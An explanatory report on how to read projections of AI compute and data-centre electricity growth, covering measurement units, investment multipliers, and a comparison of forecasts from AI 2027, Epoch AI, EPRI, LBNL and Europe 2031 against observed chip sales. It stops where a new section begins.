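# How reliable are projections of AI compute growth and of the effects of coordinated investment?

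## What the projections measure and what "multiplier" means

AI compute is the total processing capacity of chips specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies install millions of these chips in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with their own cooling and power equipment. Many organisations publish projections of how much AI compute the world will have by 2030, and how much electricity it will have to run it. When governments and companies launch a coordinated investment programme, which is a plan that directs many investments towards one goal, they often promise that each unit of public money will produce several units of investment, output or jobs. They call this ratio a multiplier.

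Checking such claims requires first knowing what each figure measures. Two projections in gigawatts may measure different things, and so may two multipliers of ten.

### From money to AI work

Money buys chips, which go into servers, and the servers fill a building. The building connects to a power supply and draws electricity, and the chips do AI work. Each common unit measures one of these steps.

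Some projections measure spending, the first stage of the buildout. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that capital expenditure by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise another 75% in 2026. Spending is only a loose guide to the number of chips, because it depends on price as well as quantity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, found that market analysts had recently cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half. Over the second half of 2025, the same analysts raised their revenue forecasts substantially, as manufacturers were moving to fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips.

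Because chips differ so much, forecasters convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak of about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The measure comes from specification sheets and leaves out how fast a chip runs real work.

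The next links carry gigawatts (GW), and here most of the confusion arises, because at least four different quantities share the unit. The smallest is the rated power of the chips alone. Servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to cover them, a factor it takes from an Nvidia reference system. The result is IT power, the capacity that the computing equipment needs. Cooling and power conversion come on top:

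facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a facility's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. It is usually averaged over a period, and Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE compares capacities and is a little higher because hot days need more cooling. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. With the other factors included, a site needs between 2.1 and 2.4 times the rated power of its chips. PUE measures only overhead, and *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) points out that two sites with similar annual consumption can still place quite different demands on the grid, for instance in how abruptly their load changes.

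Interconnection capacity, the maximum power an operator requests from the grid for a data centre, is usually the largest of the four. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), operators typically contract for the highest demand the facility could in theory reach, and they add design margins.

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, while analysts give the total amount consumed in terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A steady draw of 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 TWh.

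AI work has no agreed unit and can't be inferred from electricity use. The IEA reports that the energy needed per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. The company that owns the chips is also not always the one using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts compute used separately from compute owned, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Adding a developer's total to its cloud provider's would count the rented chips twice.

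### One campus, several sizes

A hypothetical campus has a 1 GW grid connection and uses 50% of that capacity on average over the year, so it consumes 1 GW × 0.5 × 8,760 hours, or about 4.4 TWh a year. Its IT power is 700 megawatts (MW), its peak PUE is 1.2, and the developer has also announced a second phase of the same size, on which no work has begun. The figures below all describe this project.

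| Reported size | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2,000 MW | Announced capacity, both phases |
| 1,000 MW | Interconnection capacity, first phase |
| 840 MW | Peak facility power |
| 700 MW | IT power |
| 500 MW | Average draw from the grid |
| about 400 MW | Rated power of the chips alone |
| 4.4 TWh a year | Electricity used |
| about 750,000 H100e | AI compute |
| about $27 billion | Capital cost |

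The last two rows need conversion rates. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. A gigawatt of facility power typically costs $30 billion, so a "cost per gigawatt" is ambiguous unless it specifies IT or facility power. The compute row uses a ratio from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 to about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 1,100 watts per H100e. The same source's figures for the end of 2023 (0.2 GW and 100,000 H100e) give about 2,000 watts. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a conversion rate is out of date within two years.

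The 50% is the least certain number in the example. Smith and colleagues use it for American data centres as a whole but call the real figure poorly documented. It should be well below 100%, because operators fill their halls gradually, keep redundant capacity and take equipment down for maintenance. Even a full site may not reach its rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that a simulated 10 MW facility peaked at about 7.3 MW with every server node in use. Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body, puts likely use of power capacity between 50% and 80% in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). At 80%, the hypothetical campus would consume 7 TWh, 60% more than at 50%.

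"Utilisation" also changes meaning with the equipment. For a grid connection, it is average draw divided by the contracted maximum. *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency* (Rahkonen, 2026) defines IT power utilisation as the average power of the computing equipment divided by its potential maximum. Smith and colleagues use the word for how hard a server computes, and assume 80% for training models and 20% in 2030 for inference, which is running finished models for users. All three differ from the load factor, which is average demand divided by the highest demand actually reached. In an example from Energy Central's *The Puzzle of Low Data Center Utilization Rates*, a site with a load factor of 90% can use only about 72% of its capacity if its demand peaks at 80% of that capacity.

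These distinctions can change which of two published projections ranks higher. Smith and colleagues' main case has American data centres using 649 TWh in 2030, which at 50% utilisation corresponds to 148 GW of interconnection capacity. *Powering Intelligence*, an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) study by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects 790 TWh in its highest scenario, with 132 GW of IT capacity. Smith and colleagues' projection is therefore higher in gigawatts, even though it has data centres using 141 TWh less electricity.

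Household comparisons go wrong in the same way. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) equates a 1,000 MW data centre with 800,000 homes, or an average of 1.25 kilowatts per home. That is close to an average American household's use, so the comparison is accurate only for a site that runs at full power all year. The invented campus would use as much as about 400,000 homes.

### Stock and flow, announced and operating

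Growth in AI compute can mean growth in the stock, which is the total that exists at a given time, or in the flow, which is the amount added over a period. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while the amount added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Neither growth rate implies the other. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100 equivalents, buyers added about 13 million during the year. If they added 13 million again the next year, the flow would not grow, but the stock would still rise by two thirds.

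The 20 million figure counts chips sold. Because installation takes time, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters. The sales data also do not subtract retired chips, but Epoch AI expects retirements to have a small effect while the installed base, meaning equipment in operation, grows this fast.

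The gap is wider for buildings. Uptime Institute lists 7,000 MW of announced capacity for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,632 MW of IT power there when the campus is completed in 2028. Including cooling and power conversion would raise that to perhaps 2,000 MW of facility power, so the choice of unit explains little of the difference. Most of it arises because Epoch AI includes planned sites only if construction has started and completion looks likely. Operating sites can also be below their planned capacity. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026, against 1,925 MW planned.

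The realisation rate is the share of requested or announced capacity that is operating by the promised date. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposals above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their projected power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be used. This calculation leaves out the power used at partly filled sites, so under its own assumptions 25% is closer to a minimum than a central estimate. Utilities also find that customers commit to only part of the capacity they request. S&P Global (2025) reported that the American utility AEP had customer commitments for 24 GW of new demand by 2030, against 190 GW of requests.

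### Forecasts, scenarios and targets

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions, which its makers need not think likely. A target is what somebody wants to happen.

The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) warns against reading any single scenario in the agency's long-term energy outlook as a forecast. Some of the scenarios are exploratory and project forward from present policies, while others are normative and work back from a goal such as net zero emissions by 2050. EPRI's data centre scenarios are also exploratory. Its low case assumes that most projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning operate by 2030. Its high case assumes that all projects in both groups operate by then, along with 30% of those in early planning.

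A range of scenarios, unlike a confidence interval, has no probability attached. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for many of its chip estimates, and those intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Smith and colleagues instead got their range of 521 to 843 TWh by setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value at once, which they consider unlikely. A company's projection of its own capacity is only partly a forecast, because the company can spend money to make it come true and may gain if investors believe it.

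### Who uses the projections, and what errors cost

People who forecast AI progress use compute as an input. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, projects that the world's AI compute will grow from 10 million to 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2027. If such a figure is too high, the dates that depend on it will be too early and institutions may prepare for the wrong years, but if it is too low, they have less time than they think.

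Grid planners have the most to lose from a wrong forecast because they must commit first. Stephen Bessasparis of the consultancy E3 writes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* that a large gas plant takes about four years to plan and build, and an overhead transmission line more than ten. His example of over-forecasting is a public power agency in Washington State that expected demand to keep growing at 7% a year and began building five nuclear plants. It finished only one, and in 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region still pay for reactors that never ran. His example of under-forecasting is California in August 2020, when demand in a heatwave exceeded planning targets and, with other factors, led to power cuts for nearly half a million people. Texas planners,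 who expect demand to more than double between 2025 and 2035, now have to choose between the risks of building too much and building too little.

Investors who overestimate demand are left with half-empty buildings and chips that age quickly, while those who underestimate it pay higher prices for scarce computing power. Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Governments take on some of both risks for other people when they grant tax exemptions to attract data centres, and when their regulators decide whether households or data centre owners pay for a power line that turns out to be unnecessary. Bessasparis favours deposits and take-or-pay contracts, which charge a data centre for power it reserved but did not use.

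### Three ratios called a multiplier

A programme's leverage ratio is the total investment attributed to it divided by the public money or guarantee. If a government puts €1 billion into a data centre programme and private firms add €9 billion, the ratio is 10. The European Union promised a ratio of 15 for its 2015 investment fund. The ratio doesn't show how much investment the public money caused, because it would still be 10 even if the firms had been going to build everything without help.

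Additionality is the part of the investment that would not have happened without the programme. If the firms would have built €7 billion worth anyway, €3 billion of the €10 billion is additional. Crowding out is the loss of other investment or activity because the programme takes its capital, labour or equipment. If the new sites take electricians and transformers that a factory needed, and €1 billion of factory construction never happens as a result, the programme has raised the country's investment by €2 billion, or €2 per public euro, although its leverage ratio is 10.

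The output multiplier is the change in gross domestic product (GDP) caused by one unit of extra spending. GDP counts what a country produces, so money spent on imported servers adds nothing to it. Servers and networks make up about two thirds of a data centre's cost in Epoch AI's cost model. Suppose GDP ends up €0.9 billion higher after workers have spent their wages and the factory has gone unbuilt. The output multiplier is then 0.9 per euro of public money but 0.45 per euro of the €2 billion in net new investment, so the denominator needs to be stated. Both figures already account for crowding out, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

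The jobs multiplier is the total number of jobs created for each job created directly. If the finished sites employ 200 people, and suppliers and local shops take on 500 more, the multiplier is 3.5. Some publications leave the direct jobs out of the total, which would give 2.5 here. The multiplier can be high simply because a data centre employs few people. In this example, the public money comes to about €1.4 million per job. If half of the 700 workers left other jobs that nobody refilled, the cost per extra job is twice that.

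## Forecasting the world's stock of AI chips

Forecasters estimate the future stock of AI compute in two main ways. One is to estimate supply from how many AI chips factories can make each year and how powerful those chips will be. The other is to measure how fast compute has been growing and extend the trend. Extending a trend is easier because it requires only past data, but it doesn't show when an input is about to run short. The supply method takes more work, but it can show why growth might slow.

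### Building up from chip supply

In April 2025, Romeo Dean used the supply method for the AI 2027 compute forecast, published by the AI Futures Project. Dean splits growth into two parts. Chip efficiency, meaning computing performance per unit of chip area, grows 1.35x a year. Chip production, meaning the total area of AI chips made, grows 1.65x a year.

1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23

Dean rounds this up to 2.25x a year.

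The efficiency figure of 1.35x a year continues a historical trend, which Dean compared with Nvidia's product plans. The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to reach 6 × 10¹⁵ in 2027 with 2.4 times the chip area. That is 2.5 times the performance per unit of area in three years, almost the same as growth of 1.35x a year. Rubin's performance was itself a guess, however, which weakens this evidence. Dean attributed the gain over Nvidia's previous chip to a larger die (1.2x), a newer manufacturing process (1.7x) and other improvements (1.1x). Those multiply to 2.24x, but the forecast uses 2.4x.

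The production figure depends on which input is scarcest. An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins the two closely enough for data to move quickly between them. Dean judged that wafers would be plentiful until 2027, because in 2023 AI chips had used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6x a year but had achieved 2.5x in 2024, so Dean assumed 2x, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package. This gives growth of about 1.65x a year. Dean applied the same two numbers to memory.

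| AI 2027 forecast | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute added (millions of H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year end (millions of H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Power needed (GW) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |
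| Spending on AI data centres ($ billion) | 110 | 270 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Dean summarizes the forecast as the stock of AI chips growing 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Growth at that rate would give 93 million, and reaching 100 million takes 2.31x a year. The figures differ because Dean applies the growth rates of chip efficiency and production to the stock, when they describe growth in the amount produced each year. If annual production grows 2.23x a year from the 5 million H100e made in 2024, it adds about 91 million over three years. With the 8.5 million that already existed, the total is about 100 million.

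The result is sensitive to the two judgements about packaging and memory. If TSMC and the memory makers had only kept to plans for 1.6x growth, and newer chips were still harder to make, the stock would reach about 63 million at the end of 2027. If they doubled output every year and the added difficulty had no effect on output, it would reach about 157 million. Factories make 60% of the 2027 stock in 2027, so a delay of a few months to one generation of chips would look like a large error in the forecast.

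A small part of the forecast also depends on the scenario it was written for. Dean raised the 2027 efficiency figure from 2.2 to 2.4, expecting AI companies to be automating chip design by then. Without that increase, the projected 2027 stock would be about 95 million.

### Extending a trend

*Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, extends a trend to forecast how much power the largest single training run will need, which is a different quantity from the world's stock of chips. Training compute for the leading models has grown 4x to 5x a year. Power has grown more slowly because chips do more computation per watt each year and developers have spread the computation over longer training runs.

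growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in training time)

Leading AI chips have become 40% more energy-efficient each year. Training time used to grow by 26% to 50% a year, but many runs now last more than 100 days, and Epoch AI and EPRI expect growth of only 10% to 20% because companies want to release models quickly. With mid-range values, including 4.5x annual growth in training compute, the power needed for the largest runs would grow by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8x a year. Historically, it has grown 2.2x a year. The published range is 2.2x to 2.9x, and since the largest runs already exceeded 100 MW in 2025, they would need between 4 and 16 GW by 2030.

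That formula includes no limits on power, chip manufacturing capacity or spending. Epoch AI and EPRI acknowledge that they did not model in detail the constraints on supplying so much power, and that growth at the upper end may not be feasible. They also expect the price of a frontier model to reach hundreds of billions of dollars at some point, probably after 2030. They assume that developers who can't train for longer will buy larger clusters, but point out that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute.

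If a single training run used several gigawatts, the world total would be much larger, because several companies train models at this scale and each also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI and EPRI considered it plausible that worldwide AI capacity would exceed 100 GW by 2030.

Trend forecasts of the stock depend heavily on which years the forecaster uses. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, and that the total for all major chip designers had grown 3.3x a year since 2022. Starting from the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the stock would reach 1.3 billion H100e by the end of 2030 at the slower rate and 7.8 billion at the faster one. The faster trend includes the rush to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You,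 2026) found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023.

Growth in the compute added each year can also be estimated from spending. Epoch AI expected the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure to keep growing by about 70% a year in 2026, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of 2.2x a year. In 2025, spending grew about 70% but the compute added grew 2.7x, likely in part because companies moved more of their budgets to AI servers. Dean had expected this shift and assumed, for instance, that Microsoft would raise AI servers' share of its budget from 55% to 70%.

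### A ceiling from lithography machines

A supply ceiling is the most compute that one scarce input would allow if everything else were abundant. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, has a compute forecast that calculates this ceiling for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The forecast builds on an estimate by the chip researcher Dylan Patel and assumes that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. In theory, they could make 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards.

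That averages 130 to 145 GW a year over six years. If all 700 machines were running from the start, each would account for roughly 0.2 GW a year. Many will arrive later, so the assumed output per machine must be higher. The conversion also requires an assumption about how much power each unit of chip area will use, because the machines limit how much chip area can be produced, not how much power it uses.

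The team then halves the total to 390–430 GW, because phones and other products also need EUV machines and because memory or packaging may run short first. They describe their 2031 estimate of 373 GW as within this conservative bound.

The comparison makes the 373 GW estimate look slightly harder to reach than it is, because the estimate includes about 30 GW that already existed at the start of 2026, while the ceiling covers only new production. Ignoring retirements, manufacturers would have to add 343 GW, or between 39% and 44% of what the machines could make. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that AI chips get 50% of the machines' capacity, and changes by about 80 GW for every ten percentage points. At 30%, the stock in 2031 could not exceed about 290 GW. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. That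 is a share of production rather than of the machines' capacity, but it suggests how much capacity would have to move away from other products.

Europe 2031 started from the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate of 435 GW by 2030 and lowered it to about 370 GW by 2031. It projects that supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography, will slow growth from a historical 3.4x a year to 2.2x now and 1.25x by 2031. These growth rates are for power, so they are lower than the rates for H100e.

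The two totals are for different years, which makes the cut look smaller than it is. A draft of the Europe 2031 forecast attributes an estimate of 300 GW by 2030 to newer work by the AI Futures Project, then forthcoming as part of a scenario called AI 2030. Europe 2031 extends this estimate by one year, to 373 GW, by fitting a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The estimate for 2030 therefore fell from 435 GW to 300 GW, or by 31%.

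The forecast of 435 GW in 2030 was already hard to reconcile with Dean's text. Dean expected wafer shortages to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027. In the April 2025 table, companies add 33 GW in 2027. If annual additions then grew 1.25x a year, the stock would be about 220 GW in 2030. Chips that use more power for their size would raise this total, but to reach 435 GW, the whole stock would have to grow 1.9x a year from 2027 to 2030.

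Europe 2031 says that a slowdown caused by lithography is already observable, citing Epoch AI's chip sales data. Those data show slower growth than in 2023, but most of the difference comes from the end of that year's surge. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Wafers were not the scarce input in this period, so lithography can't explain the slowdown so far, though it is a sensible reason to expect slower growth later in the decade. Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, reports that the energy analytics company Enverus also considers new EUV machines essential to growth through 2030, and recommends checking orders for them every quarter. Those orders would show a lithography slowdown earlier than chip sales would.

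### What chip sales show so far

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so the outcomes are estimates too. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models and converts it to units using estimated prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025. Epoch AI has less evidence for other companies and is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. For most chips, the top of its 90% interval is about twice the bottom.

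Dean forecast a stock of 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million had been sold by then, of which 12 to 16 million were operating. Any error in the forecast is within the uncertainty of current estimates.

Dean's forecast came close partly because two errors cancelled out. If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, it was about 6.7 million at the end of 2024. Dean started from a higher figure, 8.5 million, but expected growth of only 2.1x. Both sources estimate that companies added about 5 million H100e in 2024, so the disagreement is over older chips. Dean counted 4 million at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's growth rates imply less than 2 million. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so they probably miss some older chips. If they do, the stock did not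 quite triple in 2025.

Growth since then has been a little faster than Dean expected. Dean forecast that the compute added each year would grow 2.2x to 2.4x annually, and Juniewicz and You found 2.5x. At 2.5x, companies would add about 33 million H100e in 2026 and end the year with about 53 million, compared with 40 million in the forecast. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6x, which would lead to nearly the same total. If the trend continued, total sales would pass 100 million H100e in the third quarter of 2027. If installation took three months, the chips would be running at about the date Dean gave.

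Late 2026 sales of Google's TPUs fit this pattern. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that Broadcom shipped Google about 800,000 of these chips in the third quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is twice the previous quarter's figure, and as much as Dean estimated for all the AI chips made in 2023. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, and says the company expected $21.7 billion in the next. Nvidia had recorded no revenue from Rubin, its newest line of chips, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July, so the effect of those chips is still to come.

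Dean also identified the right bottlenecks. In 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025.

The forecast was a good guide to compute but did much worse on power. Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, about half the capacity of roughly 30 GW that Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026. The error came from converting compute to power. Dean assumed that new equipment would need 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including cooling and other overheads, but OpenAI's fleet needed about 1,100 watts per H100e at the end of that year. At OpenAI's rate, 16 million H100e would need almost 18 GW.

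Spending has grown faster than Dean forecast. He expected spending on AI data centres to be $400 billion in 2025, $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, though some of it was unrelated to AI. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion before the end of the year. For the leading AI company, Dean projected compute costs of $16 billion in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. Media reports put OpenAI's compute costs at $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

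*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own forecasts, finds that compute growth was mostly on pace. Its more often quoted headline result, that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted speed, is an average across categories that include coding tests, company valuations and how much AI speeds up AI research, so it does not measure compute growth alone. Seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, and when the graders gave each prediction equal weight, the average rose to 75% and the median to 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months later than predicted.

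The largest training run may be the exception on compute. The graders' best guess is that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, though they stress that this is very uncertain. Dean had expected a run with four times the compute of its predecessor to finish in February 2026. A pause like this would be a bigger problem for the forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, which covers only the largest run. Data centres are keeping up. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or 2.3x a year, which is near the bottom of the 2.2x to 2.9x range. However, a company may not use a whole site for one training run.

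### Who owns and uses the chips

Dean expected a few companies to hold a growing share of the stock, and their share has grown so far. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates with the companies' capital expenditure to estimate each company's share of Nvidia's chips. The forecast was less accurate for individual owners. Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21% to 18% by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI estimated it at about a quarter at the end of 2025.

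AI developers' share of compute use is rising too. Dean assumed that OpenAI would be the leading developer and projected that its share of the world's compute would grow from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, when it would have around 10 GW. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of operating compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts.

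So far, the leading developers have grown their compute faster than the world's stock of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies together hold 20% of the stock and grow their compute 4x a year, while the stock grows 3x. They would hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the stock, so a forecast of chip production could also be used to forecast their compute.

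### Why China has 11% or 5%

Europe 2031 puts China's current share of the world's AI compute at about 11% in gigawatts and about 5% in H100e. Both figures are based on Epoch AI's ownership data. They differ because the chips in China need more power for the same amount of computation. For 5% of the compute to need 11.5% of the power, those chips must use about 2.5 times as many watts per H100e as chips elsewhere.

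Epoch AI's chip-by-chip sales data show where this comes from. Dividing each chip's rated power by its performance gives the last column below.

| Chip | Rated power (watts) | H100e per chip | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 380 | 0.93 | 410 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 700 | 0.77 | 910 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 400 | 0.35 | 1,130 |
| Nvidia H20 | 400 | 0.15 | 2,670 |

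Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with less computing power than the H100 to comply with American export rules. It needs far more watts per H100e than Huawei's Ascend chips. Together, the H20s and Ascend chips that Epoch AI recorded for the first three quarters of 2024 averaged about 1,740 watts per H100e, or 2.5 times the H100's figure.

Europe 2031 uses the gigawatt share because it suits questions about electricity and grid connections. The choice of measure makes little difference when comparing Europe with the United States, since both use the same hardware. For questions about which country can train the most capable models, the 5% share is more informative, because less efficient chips draw more power for the same computation. But H100e ignores the speed of a chip's memory, which often limits how fast a finished model can serve users. Li found that the world's capacity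 to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year when raw compute grew 2.6x.

Other estimates of China's share measure where chips go or who uses them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, and 72% to the United States. Epoch AI based those figures on customs records, which track where chips go, not who owns them. Dean tried to estimate use, and put China's share at 14% at the end of 2024. That figure included about half of the compute outside the United States and China, because much of that compute was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Dean thought Chinese companies were probably using it.

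## Forecasting electricity use from equipment shipments

In the AI 2027 forecast, Dean converted chips to electricity use with a single number for each year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory, do the conversion in steps. They count the servers that companies buy, estimate how much electricity each kind uses in a year, and add the electricity for cooling and other overheads.

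The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this method a bottom-up model. The alternatives are top-down models, which start from regional or national energy statistics, and extrapolation of past growth. Speculative building projects can't inflate a bottom-up model's estimates, because it counts only equipment. But it needs many inputs, and companies publish few of them.

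The forecast does not use the amount of AI work the servers do as an input. Efficiency gains per task therefore change the forecast only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or using them less.

### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Smith and colleagues published the latest version of LBNL's model in June 2026, using shipment data up to November 2025. They start with forecasts from the market research firm IDC, which counted about 7 million AI chips shipped in 2024 and expects 19 million in 2030. About a quarter of them are custom chips, such as Google's TPUs, and the rest are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD.

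The researchers then assign the chips to servers. They treat each unit within a large rack as a separate server, so an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. Next, they work out how many servers are in operation:

installed base = last year's installed base + shipments − retirements

LBNL's central projection, the reference case, assumes that AI servers retire after five years, so the stock in 2030 consists of everything shipped from 2026 to 2030. None of those servers had shipped when Smith and colleagues collected their data, so the AI part of the 2030 projection depends entirely on forecast sales. Chip buyers place orders six months to two years ahead, and forecasts beyond that are much less certain.

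| LBNL reference case, United States | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips shipped during the year | 7 million | 19 million |
| Servers with AI chips shipped during the year | 1.5 million | 4.4 million |
| AI servers installed | 4.2 million | 19 million |
| Other servers installed | 26.7 million | 29.6 million |
| Average PUE, all data centres | 1.45 | 1.36 |
| Electricity use | 192 TWh | 649 TWh |

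The next step is power per server. Rated power is the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet, and a busy server usually draws only a fraction of it. An idle server still draws some power, which Smith and colleagues put at 20% of the rated figure for AI servers. They average the two states:

average power = operational power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here refers to the server itself. Smith and colleagues put it at 80% for training and 20% for inference in 2030. They expect training to account for 20% of AI server power that year and inference for 80%, so average utilisation is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%, or 32%.

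Take an AI server with a rated power of 10 kilowatts (kW), and assume that it draws 70% of this when busy. The calculation for 2030 is:

- operational power: 10 kW × 0.7 = 7 kW
- idle power: 10 kW × 0.2 = 2 kW
- average power: 7 kW × 0.32 + 2 kW × 0.68 = 3.6 kW
- electricity used by the server in a year: 3.6 kW × 8,760 hours = about 31,500 kWh
- electricity including overheads, at a PUE of 1.136: about 35,800 kWh

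The server averages little more than a third of its rated power, and idling accounts for 38% of the electricity it uses.

The PUE of 1.136 is LBNL's estimate for buildings that house AI equipment. It is hard to reconcile with the national average of 1.36, since AI servers will use most of the electricity. If every AI server were in a building with a PUE of 1.136, all the other equipment would need a PUE of about 2 for the average to be 1.36. Presumably the model places many AI servers in less efficient buildings.

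Smith and colleagues repeat the calculation for each type of server, then add storage and networking. Of the 649 TWh in 2030, AI servers use about 357 TWh, other servers 68 TWh, and storage and networking about 50 TWh. Cooling and power conversion use the remaining 170 TWh or so.

The total is 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, as forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. Data centres used 4.7% in 2024. They would account for 33% of the growth in US electricity use from 2024 to 2030 if NERC's forecast includes the same data centre demand as LBNL's.

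### What moves the 2030 result

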